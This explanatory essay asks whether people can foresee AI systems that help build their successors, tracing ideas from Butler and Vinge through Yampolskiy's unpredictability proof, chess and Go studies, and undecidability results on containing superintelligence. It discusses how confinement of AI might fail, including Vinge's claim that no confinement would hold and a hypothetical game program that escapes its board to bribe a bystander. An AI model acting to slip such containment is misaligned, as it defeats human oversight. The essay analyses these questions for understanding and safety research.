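# Can humans analyse or anticipate AI systems that help shape their own development?

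## What the claim says and where it comes from

Companies that build artificial intelligence increasingly use their existing AI systems to write training code, run experiments and check results when developing more capable successors. These successors then do a larger share of the same work, which creates a self-improvement loop. Here, a successor means any AI system that an earlier AI system partly designed, trained or modified.

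Some writers hold that people can follow a technology while people are inventing it, but can no longer do so once the inventors are machines that outthink them. A regulator drafting rules for the systems of two years from now has to anticipate what those systems will be like, and so does a company deciding how much testing its next model needs. If nobody can anticipate AI systems that help shape their own development, both the regulator and the company are guessing.

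### Three readings

The sentence "humans cannot analyse or anticipate AI systems that help shape their own development" could mean at least three things:

- Strong reading: humans can know nothing useful about where a self-improvement loop leads.
- Moderate reading: humans cannot analyse the loop completely, although they can know some general features of it.
- Weak reading: the loop makes foresight harder and shorter in range, by degree only.

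The strong reading is so sweeping that one reliable fact about where the loop leads would refute it, provided the fact helped someone make a decision. The weak reading is much harder to refute. On that reading, more effort, better instruments and more time would restore the lost foresight, so a critic would have to identify something that no amount of extra effort would let people foresee.

The moderate reading has a different problem in that it is almost trivially true if taken literally. Nobody has a complete analysis of a national economy or a large piece of commercial software either, yet people manage both, if imperfectly. The moderate reading is worth arguing about only if people need to understand the part they can't analyse. Whether they do depends almost entirely on which general features remain knowable and how much anyone can do with them.

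The premise "we cannot tell what the system will do next" is plausible, but it supports the moderate reading at most. It is easy to confuse with the stronger claim "we cannot tell anything about where this is going" because the two sound similar.

To analyse a process is to explain how it works, to predict it is to say what will happen, and to anticipate it is to be ready for what may happen without forecasting a specific outcome. Seismologists can explain why faults slip but cannot name the day of the next large earthquake, and engineers in Tokyo still build towers that survive one. People can also predict what they cannot explain, for example by correctly extending a steady trend by a year without knowing why it is steady. So even a very good argument that nobody can predict a self-improvement loop leaves open whether people can explain the loop or prepare for it.

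### Four things to predict

People often confuse four things they might try to predict: a system's actions, a successor's properties, the pace of progress and the eventual outcome.

Suppose a company asks its model, A, to redesign the procedure for training its next version, B. A may change the mix and order of B's training data and the reward signal that marks B's answers as good or bad. The company wants the same test scores for less money.

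The engineers probably cannot predict A's exact actions, such as which line of the training code it will change tomorrow, because if they had known the best change they would have made it themselves. They can still rule out some actions. For instance, A will not edit a file it cannot open, so long as the access controls work.

Some of B's properties are easier to predict than others. A is working towards a fixed set of test scores, so B will probably reach them. But if A's new reward signal slightly favours long answers, B may turn out wordy or sound more certain than it should, though nobody asked for either. Reading A's edits line by line may not reveal this in advance, because B's habits come from the training run and are not written in the code.

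The pace is how soon C follows B and D follows C. If B is better than A at redesigning training, C might arrive sooner. It might also arrive later, if A has already found the easy improvements or if every trial run still occupies the company's chips for three weeks. Economists and AI researchers have built growth models of this process, with conflicting results.

The outcome is a further question, including who controls the systems after many rounds, who has gained and lost, and whether people can still change course. Much of that depends on competitors, laws and customers, and the training code contains no information about them.

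People can be unable to predict one of these and still be able to predict the others. Engineers who could not have guessed any of A's edits may still be quite sure that the training bill will fall, and they may understand every edit yet have no idea what the world will look like after the twentieth model. The claim that "the loop is unpredictable" can therefore be tested only once the speaker says what nobody can predict.

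### How much of the work AI systems do

Self-improvement loops also come in degrees, and foresight looks different at each of them:

1. AI systems write code to specifications that people have drawn up.
2. AI systems carry out whole research tasks that people assign.
3. AI systems choose the research directions.
4. AI systems close the loop, and no person takes part between one successor and the next.

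While people write the specifications, their plan is a decent forecast of what the next system will contain. When they only assign the tasks, they still know which questions are being studied but may not know the methods. Once AI systems choose the directions, people have to find out what the questions were. If the loop closes so that no step depends on human input, people no longer control the pace either.

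As of autumn 2026, the companies' own figures place current practice mostly in the lower half of this scale. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure measures only who writes the code, so it could reach 100% while people still chose every project and judged every result.

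OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that people still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security's article on the announcement, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), noted that over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had still needed human intervention.

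It is harder to say whether anything has reached the third degree. According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, but we can't tell from that percentage who chose the direction. Each company here is also assessing itself by its own method. The descriptions of what people still do are probably better evidence than the percentages, and neither company describes a loop that runs without people.

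### From Butler to Vinge

Unease about machines that make machines is older than the electronic computer. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, by Taylor and Dorin, recounts that Benjamin Disraeli, the future British prime minister, called the sight of machines making machines "the mystery of mysteries" in an 1844 novel. Darwin's work turned this unease into an argument. In June 1863, four years after *The Origin of Species*, a young English author named Samuel Butler published a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines* in a Christchurch newspaper. He observed that machinery had developed far faster than any animal or plant. He wrote that humans were "creating our own successors" and would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

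Butler was fairly confident that this would go well. He thought the machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. He then raised the possibility that machines might one day have reproductive organs of their own, but he was vague about the mechanism, describing them as developed "in a manner which we are hardly yet able to conceive".

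He later described other outcomes, however. Taylor and Dorin discuss a second letter, from 1865, in which machines are extensions of the human body and improve the species, and the novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which they are closer to parasites and the human body risks withering away. He thus drew three different futures from the same premise in nine years, though readers have never agreed on how far he was joking. This suggests that very little about the outcome follows from "machines evolve" alone, though it hardly proves that the outcome is unknowable. In the part of *Erewhon* that has aged best, people put labour and thought into making machines "breed better and better" because they believe it is in their interest, so nobody ever has to decide to hand anything over.

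Pulp fiction writers made the stronger claims early. In S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929), machines design their own offspring, and the narrator remarks that people of the early twentieth century could no more have imagined what followed than the first ape to pull branches together for shelter could have foreseen a cathedral. In John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), machines design a super-intelligent machine, which sets off further rounds of design, each more sophisticated than the last.

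The word "singularity" entered the discussion through a second-hand report of a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, a tribute published in 1958, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity", in Ulam's paraphrase, "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". This remark does not make the unknowability claim, though people often cite it as the origin. Von Neumann, as Ulam reports him, was talking about whether human affairs would continue in their present form, not whether anyone could foresee what would replace them. The remark also does not mention intelligent machines.

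Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made a claim specifically about foresight. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular assumption that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, so that whatever people build stays under their control. His counterexample was a program that played checkers. It scored each possible move by weighting several factors, such as pieces won or lost and how freely the remaining pieces could move. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed the record of past games, worked out which weighting would have fitted the wins best, and resumed play with that weighting. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

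Wiener allowed that people might always be able to understand such a machine's behaviour "sooner or later", but he thought they might understand it too late. A machine can finish its task long before anyone has worked out how it did so, and by then even correct human criticism no longer matters. An off switch is therefore not enough if the operator does not know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he receives no signal telling him where his limbs are.

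Strictly speaking, this is the weak reading, since Wiener adds only delay. But if understanding each new system takes longer than the system takes to produce the next one, the people studying it fall further behind with every round, and their understanding comes too late to help them intervene. The checkers program had no successors and Wiener did not discuss a runaway process, but his argument extends uncomfortably easily to one.

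The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of runaway improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Today the phrase usually means a self-improvement loop that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Good gave no such timescale, and none follows from his argument, because each machine could design a better one without the improvements being large or fast.

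Good claimed to know that the loop would run away, but not what the later machines would be like or whether people would be glad of them. Later retellings tend to leave out this modesty. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought his own theory of the brain would explain its behaviour in part. Of the machines that came afterwards he wrote, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?", though he added that people would probably build the machine in their own image. An economist had put John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at 100,000 million pounds or more. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times as much, but remarked that "the sign is uncertain". The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make humanity redundant.

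Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, developed Good's modesty into the thesis that humans cannot foresee what follows the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. In a 1983 magazine column, the earliest quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he called the coming transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He gave the full statement ten years later in a talk at a symposium in Ohio, which NASA printed in *Vision-21* (1993). In that talk, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) credited Good with the essence of the runaway but complained that he had not followed it through. Vinge wrote that the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence would be "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction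 writers had noticed this first because their work involved extrapolating, and they kept finding that they could not see past that point. He was blunter in an interview with Kelly (1995), *Singular Visionary*, where he said that things beyond that point are "completely unknowable".

These statements of the strong reading are about as plain as any, but they are hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, which is full of predictions. Vinge expected the runaway to go faster than any previous technical revolution. He argued that no physical confinement would hold a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers. He listed human extinction among the possibilities. He also described strongly superhuman minds in some detail, predicting that they would communicate at bandwidths far beyond speech and would copy and merge parts of themselves. He conceded that he had nothing but analogies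 only when he asked what the world would look like a month or two after the event. He was forecasting the pace and the successors' properties, and he made a few guesses about the outcome. A writer who fully believed the strong reading would have had to stop much sooner, so in practice Vinge followed the moderate reading.

Vinge's essay prompted a published debate in 1998, and people still repeat the slogan without most of his qualifications. Looking back in a 2001 interview, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also quotes, he explained that the future would be "in some sense unknowable" because "the creative impetus would not be from us". His reason rests on the idea that a mind cannot foresee what a better mind will come up with, rather than on speed or complexity.

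## Whether a less capable mind can predict a more capable one

Vinge's claim that a mind cannot foresee what a better mind will come up with rests on an argument that is easiest to follow in chess. Suppose an amateur could always say in advance where a grandmaster would move. She could then sit down at any board, ask herself what the grandmaster would play there, and play it. In steps, the argument runs:

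1. Anyone who can predict every move a better player would make can make those moves herself.
2. Anyone who makes the same moves as the better player in every position plays as well as that player.
3. The amateur does not play as well as the grandmaster.
4. Therefore the amateur cannot predict every move the grandmaster would make.

The argument is valid, and in chess all its premises look true. Elsewhere, people cannot always copy what they predict. A tennis fan may know exactly where a champion is going to serve and still be unable to serve there. The argument therefore applies to a mind that chooses better, but not to one that only carries out its choices better. If an AI system outdid its engineers only by working faster and never tiring, they might predict its choices quite well given enough time, though Wiener worried that they might not have it.

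The predictor also has to do the thinking herself. An engineer can often find out a chess program's next move by running a copy of it, but then she is reading a move the copy computed rather than working it out herself.

The argument is only that an amateur cannot predict every move a grandmaster makes. Amateurs predict many of these moves correctly, partly because there is sometimes only one legal way out of check. The argument puts no limit on how many they can get right, short of all of them.

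### What Yampolskiy's proof establishes

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) turned this argument into a proof that a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person, is unpredictable. He means that people cannot "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" such a system will take, even if they know its final goals. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, he argues, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

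The proof establishes only that each person will fail to predict at least one decision. An engineer could still foresee 99 out of every 100.

People's errors in predicting a more capable machine will not be random. If the machine makes a better choice than a person would have made, the person either did not foresee that choice or did not recognise its merit, or she would have made it too. People will therefore tend to miss the decisions where the machine has an advantage, and these may well be the ones that matter most.

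Yampolskiy concedes that his result "does not imply that better-than-random statistical analysis is impossible". Someone who has studied a player's past games can give one reply a 60% chance and another 30%, and find that the player chooses them about that often. He also accepts that people can sometimes predict results. The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, knew it would try to win without knowing its moves in advance.

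The proof also does not apply to checking a decision after the machine has made it. A player who would never have found a checkmate in five moves can confirm one by working through the possible replies. Similarly, model A's engineers can measure whether model B costs less to train.

Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by how far an observer's beliefs shift on seeing what the system does. He adds, as a rule of thumb, that the surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. This is a guess that does not follow from the proof, and it is doubtful in at least two kinds of case. Both appear in *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on making advanced AI safe. A perfect tic-tac-toe player cannot surprise a person who knows the basic strategies, because that person can play perfectly too. An AI system that is less capable than people overall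 can still surprise them if it searches among options that they find hard to handle.

Yampolskiy's proof does not establish his conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". Kasparov could not predict Deep Blue's next move, but he could be sure that it would be legal. Similarly, a system can be safe without anyone predicting its specific actions if something reliably confines all its possible actions to a safe range. Such confinement may be very hard to achieve, but a person's failure to predict specific actions does not show that it is impossible.

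### Unknown moves and a known result

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that it calculated 200 million moves per second. Nobody on the IBM team could have predicted its next move, but they had good reason to expect strong play. This is an example of Vingean uncertainty, which means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure what result it will reach. Anyone who has to approve a successor's design is in much the same position.

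Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on this. The Elo system rates players by their results against one another and turns a difference in rating into an expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's can expect to score, per game,

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With no lead, E is 0.5. With a lead of 400 points, the power of ten is 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a lead of 800 points, the power of ten is 0.01, so E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

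The formula doesn't use positions or moves, so somebody who has no idea how a knight moves can use it to forecast a match. The forecast is more likely to be right when the gap between the players is larger, but a larger gap doesn't make the stronger player's next move any easier to guess.

The gap is larger still in Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself, reached 5,185. By the Elo formula, a person rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600. This figure is only a rough guide, because the only way to rate such a program is to have it play other programs, but we can still predict with near certainty that the human will lose.

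AI safety researchers use a thought experiment to illustrate how someone can anticipate the result of a chess game without being able to predict the moves. Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and its amateur opponent has no idea which it will choose, so she gives each a probability of 5%. A second machine picks its moves at random, using the same probabilities. Her beliefs about the next move are the same for both machines, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat the random machine.

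A perfect reasoner could work out the likely result from the likely moves. The amateur can't, so she has to base her belief about the result on what she knows about Deep Blue's aim and its past games. That knowledge also changes how she reacts to a strange move. She will assume it is a blunder if the random machine makes it, but will suspect that she has overlooked something if Deep Blue does. But *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that Deep Blue's play in the second game of its match against Kasparov astonished him so much that he accused IBM of cheating, and he maintained the accusation for nearly 20 years.

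### Where the chess analogy breaks down

In a board game, the predictor has a complete list of the possible moves. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier version of AlphaGo Zero, played the leading professional Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game surprised both him and the commentators. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would make the same move. Even so, any spectator could have identified it beforehand as a possible move.

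Nobody has a list of the possible moves in the open world. Cognitive uncontainability means that people cannot conceive of all the strategies open to an agent. Arbital uses a stronger version of the term for an agent that knows facts people don't and can use them to form plans that people would not recognise in advance as successful. The example is an 11th-century household that wants to cool its rooms. The family might well understand a scheme to run cool river water over nearby surfaces. But if someone showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, without running the machine or explaining it, they would not see that it was a good solution, because they would not know the physics that makes it work.

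Checking works in chess because the checker knows all the rules that decide whether a move is good. People who check a machine's plan without knowing the relevant facts may read it and still be unable to tell whether it will succeed, or what else it will do, until someone carries it out.

Even in a game, a forecast based on the rules assumes that the machine can act only through the board. An Arbital page describes a hypothetical tic-tac-toe program that makes its own circuits work as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The scenario is fanciful, but every computer is part of the physical world, so the list of legal moves may not cover everything the machine can do.

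The goal is also much clearer in chess, where Deep Blue's programmers specified what counted as winning. Yampolskiy points out that outside games, people may know a system's overall goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". A company that trains a model with a reward signal knows the signal but may not know what the model has learned to pursue. If people are sure that a system is capable but unsure of its goal, they can predict only that it will probably achieve that goal, whatever it is.

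Even a known goal leaves out most of what people care about. A chess player who predicts that Deep Blue will win has predicted everything that matters, however many pieces it gives up. In the open world, how a system gets its result matters a great deal. Yampolskiy observes that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world and argues that the great majority are unsafe, mostly because of side effects. Model A may reach the test scores the company wanted and still leave model B wordy and overconfident. Someone reasoning under Vingean uncertainty could have predicted the scores but not these side effects.

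Elo forecasts also depend on many earlier games played under the same rules. An AI system doing a task for the first time has no such record, so people have to judge from its record on other tasks, which is a much weaker guide.

Strong uncontainability varies by subject. Its proponents, whom Yampolskiy quotes, point to human psychology, which is complicated and only partly understood, and where newly discovered ways of exploiting people have often been surprising. They also point out that the 10th century could not have contained the 20th, even though people had the same brains in both. Other subjects are so well understood that surprises seem very unlikely. No agent, however clever, should be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. Research on AI training is probably closer to psychology than to chemistry in this respect, since people still learn much of what works by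 trial and error. This makes it harder to foresee what a self-improvement loop will discover.

### The goldfish argument

Vinge compared humans facing posthumans, the superhuman minds of the future, to goldfish facing humans. This is a much stronger claim than the one about the amateur and the grandmaster, because the amateur knows that she is playing chess and losing, whereas a goldfish has no idea what people are doing.

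The economist Robin Hanson criticised the comparison in the 1998 debate he organised about Vinge's essay. He objected that it puts all minds on a single scale of intelligence and assumes that none can understand another much further up. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, which people can do. People also have language that can express a very wide range of claims, and sciences that study minds in general, such as computer science and neuroscience. Hanson allowed that the best account of future minds might require concepts that nobody has yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that no one could explain them to people. He added that groups of people already understand and manage things that no single member could.

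Another participant, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also doubted that the future would be unpredictable in Vinge's sense.

Vinge replied that he did not have "any killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong version of the claim, but he said that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view of superhuman minds increasingly plausible. The conscious part of such a mind might be no deeper than a person, while a vast non-conscious organisation beneath it did most of the mental work. Such a mind would be like a human with extraordinarily good intuition, which people can at least imagine.

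He was still prepared to defend the claim that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". In the terms used here, he continued to believe the strong reading but argued only for the moderate one. He also remarked that if the transition were gradual, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death". That would make little sense if people could never learn anything from such speculation.

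Hanson's reply rebuts the goldfish comparison, but it doesn't address the case of an amateur playing chess against Deep Blue. The amateur has language and can read a book on how Deep Blue searches through possible moves, yet she still can't predict its next move. A person can understand in general how a more capable mind works and still be unable to predict what it will do.

The air conditioner example shows how Hanson and Vinge can both be partly right, because Vinge's milder claim is about what people can foresee and Hanson's is about what they can come to understand. The 11th-century family could not have recognised the sketch as a solution, but their brains were no different from those of people who repair air conditioners today, so with enough teaching they could presumably have understood it. Hanson's point is useful in practice only if somebody can get the explanation out of the more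 capable mind and teach it to people.

### Whether people can learn what a superhuman system knows

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The researchers looked for ideas in its play that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

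AlphaZero's neural network represents each chess position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for the simplest pattern in the numbers that distinguished the preferred line, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version improved on positions it had not seen. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

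Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. They had to work out each concept from the examples, without a name or description. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
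| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one position that Schut and colleagues describe, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This is slow and relieves the pressure on the king, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The grandmasters could appreciate such ideas once they had seen them. One called an idea in another puzzle useful but "not natural".

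The study is very small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Each grandmaster worked on different concepts, and the new puzzles may have been easier or harder than the old ones. The study had no untaught group for comparison. The researchers acknowledge that the teaching may only have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, although they think this is less likely with players who already look for such moves. Because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed strict filtering, the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

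Even if the gains are real, four of the world's best players still disagreed with AlphaZero on 27 of the 51 puzzles after studying its solutions to similar ones. They had learned something about how it plays, but they were still far from able to predict it.

People already know some of the concepts that strong chess programs learn. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, even though it was trained without human games. But the overlap may shrink in the parts of a network that contribute most to its strength. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to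 65% in the deeper ones. This doesn't prove that the deeper layers are beyond human understanding, because they could still contain the concepts in a form that the method doesn't detect.

People can adopt a strategy without understanding why it works. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) paid 1,155 people to collect points by moving through networks of linked nodes. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards later, which people were reluctant to do. In human-only groups, one of 600 participants discovered it. A learning algorithm found it in under five minutes.

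The experiment ran for five generations of players, each learning from the one before. When the first generation included three machine players, the strategy spread to humans, and 9 of 15 such groups were still using it in the last generation, after the machines had gone. Most participants chose to learn from the highest scorer. They could see that the strategy worked before they knew what it was, and in each later generation about 30 to 50% could then describe it in writing.

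This was a favourable case, since anyone can state the strategy in a sentence. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery will last among people only if they would not normally find it themselves, can learn it and pass it on, and can see that it is better. Biologists can use AlphaFold's superhuman predictions of protein shapes, but Brinkmann and colleagues cite it as a system whose discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions.

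Professional Go and chess players have had years to learn from superhuman programs, with mixed results. Bilalić and colleagues summarise research showing that the quality of human Go moves was fairly stable until a strong free program appeared in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. Players in the South Korean army who had no access to such a program did not improve significantly, which suggests that the programs caused the gain. However, Bilalić and colleagues also analysed over 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players and found that the new neural-network programs had not yet significantly affected the best of them.

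In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much fights in different parts of the board depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Professionals have partly adopted the programs' style and now play positions with more interdependent fights, although this trend began around 2008, well before AlphaGo. Their error rates still rise as the number of fights grows, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low.

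Such systems may become easier to learn from. *AI Finds A Way (2026)*, a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, points out that models can now explain their reasoning in English. This would help a great deal if the explanations were accurate, but a fluent explanation may not accurately describe how a model reached its decision.

Learning also takes time, and AI systems keep improving in the meantime. In 2017, AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by three games to none. A few months later, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points. Human engineers made that improvement, so it was not a self-improvement loop in the sense used here. But the new version arrived within months, while Go professionals took up to two years to learn what they could from the programs available to them. If AI systems shorten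 the time between versions, people will still be studying one system when its successor replaces it.

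## What logic and computation theory prove about prediction

The amateur cannot predict Deep Blue's moves because it plays better than she does. Mathematicians have also proved limits on prediction that apply to every predictor, however clever, even when the program is only a few lines long. If these limits covered AI systems, the weak reading would be hard to defend, because no amount of extra effort would restore our ability to predict them.

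### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is the task of determining, from a program's code and input, whether it will stop. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this correctly, in a finite time, for every program and input.

Suppose someone has written one and named it `halts`. She can then use it to write another program:

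```
contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program) returns "yes":
        loop forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

`contrary` takes a program's code and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. It then does the opposite of what the checker's answer says. Suppose `contrary` is given its own code. If the checker returns "yes", `contrary` loops forever, so "yes" was wrong. If the checker returns "no", `contrary` stops, so "no" was wrong. The checker therefore fails on at least this program, no matter who wrote the checker or how it works.

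Like Yampolskiy's proof, this proves only that each predictor fails at least once. But `contrary` only has to contain a copy of the checker; it doesn't have to be more intelligent than the checker.

A yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable if no single procedure answers it correctly for every program. The halting problem is undecidable, although any particular program either stops or doesn't.

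### From halting to harm

Engineers usually care less about whether an AI system will stop than about whether it will ever do some particular thing, such as deleting the company's backups. Call this action X, and suppose someone has a checker that decides whether any given program will ever do X. To find out whether a program T stops on an input I, she writes a wrapper:

```
wrapper:
    run T on input I, in isolation
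    do X
```

The isolation prevents T from doing X itself. The rest takes four steps:

1. If T stops, the wrapper goes on to its second line and does X.
2. If T never stops, the wrapper never does X.
3. The checker for X, applied to the wrapper, would therefore reveal whether T stops.
4. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every T and I, so the checker for X cannot exist.

Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in his 1951 doctoral thesis. By Rice's theorem, any property that depends only on what programs do is undecidable if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as the number of lines, which a checker can count.

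*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applied this reasoning to AI. It supposed that engineers could keep a superintelligent system perfectly isolated while deciding whether it was safe to release. The engineers would need a procedure to determine whether running a program R on an input D would harm people. The wrapper argument, with X as a routine that harms people, rules out such a procedure.

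This result is about programs in general. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program that any computer can run, and that its input, the state of the world, may include any such program. They conclude that containing such a machine is "incomputable". They add that people may not be able to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived, because Rice's theorem also covers the property of being superintelligent.

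### Programs that people can check

The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Its main objection is that engineers don't need to check every possible program, only the one they have built, which they can design to be easy to check. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. In an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that no general method can decide whether any given program behaves like a calculator, but that this has hardly hindered people from making calculators.

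Two short programs illustrate the difference. Anyone can verify that this one never does X:

```
for n = 1 to 10:
    print n
```

The other is only two lines longer, but it is far harder to verify:

```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two prime numbers:
    n = n + 2
do X
```

A program could check each even number above 2 in turn and do X if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, is that no such number exists. Until somebody proves it, nobody can verify that the program will never do X.

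Even this program may have a proof that people haven't found yet. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder case, a simple machine with 748 internal states that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel implies that nobody can prove that it does from those axioms.

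Blanchard and colleagues also showed how much people can establish about programs that weren't designed to be checked. Turing machines are minimal computers that read and write symbols on a tape. The Busy Beaver problem is to find the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with a given number of states can take before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape. Solving it for five states requires working out which five-state machines stop. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues used the problem to illustrate how hard prediction is, noting that nobody had yet determined whether about 40 of these machines stop.

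An online collaboration, in which most contributors had no academic post, then resolved them all. The final, computer-checked proof covers 181,385,789 machines and gives the answer as 47,176,870 steps. Since no universal method exists, the contributors wrote many partial ones, each of which could settle a large family of machines. None of these methods worked on thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. The computer scientist Allen Brady had named the correct answer in 1990 and predicted that nobody would ever prove it.

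So undecidability is only weak evidence that a particular program is beyond analysis, though the analysis may still be hard. Some six-state Turing machines appear to pose very hard mathematical problems, and AI systems are vastly larger.

R may be a single, carefully designed program, but if it runs whatever programs its inputs contain, what it will do on every possible input is still undecidable. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this, arguing that the ability to run any program is plausibly part of advanced intelligence, that language models with external storage already have it, and that nobody has a promising way of building a highly intelligent system without it.

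However, a system can run an arbitrary program without letting it do arbitrary things. A web browser runs code from pages that its developers have never seen. They can't tell in general whether a page's code will ever stop, but they can have the browser cut it off after a time limit and deny it access to the user's files. Even the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues depends on this kind of isolation, because T must be unable to harm anyone while it runs, so that any harm comes from the wrapper's second line. The theorem doesn't settle whether engineers can prevent a very capable system from taking harmful actions, which is a serious practical question.

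### Time limits and the answer "unknown"

Running a program in isolation for a million steps shows whether it does X on a given input within those steps. This does not require a general solution to the halting problem. The difficulty is the number of possible inputs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation for each input, so a checker could in principle try them all. But an input of L bits has 2^L possible values. For 300 bits, or about 37 characters of text, that is roughly 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

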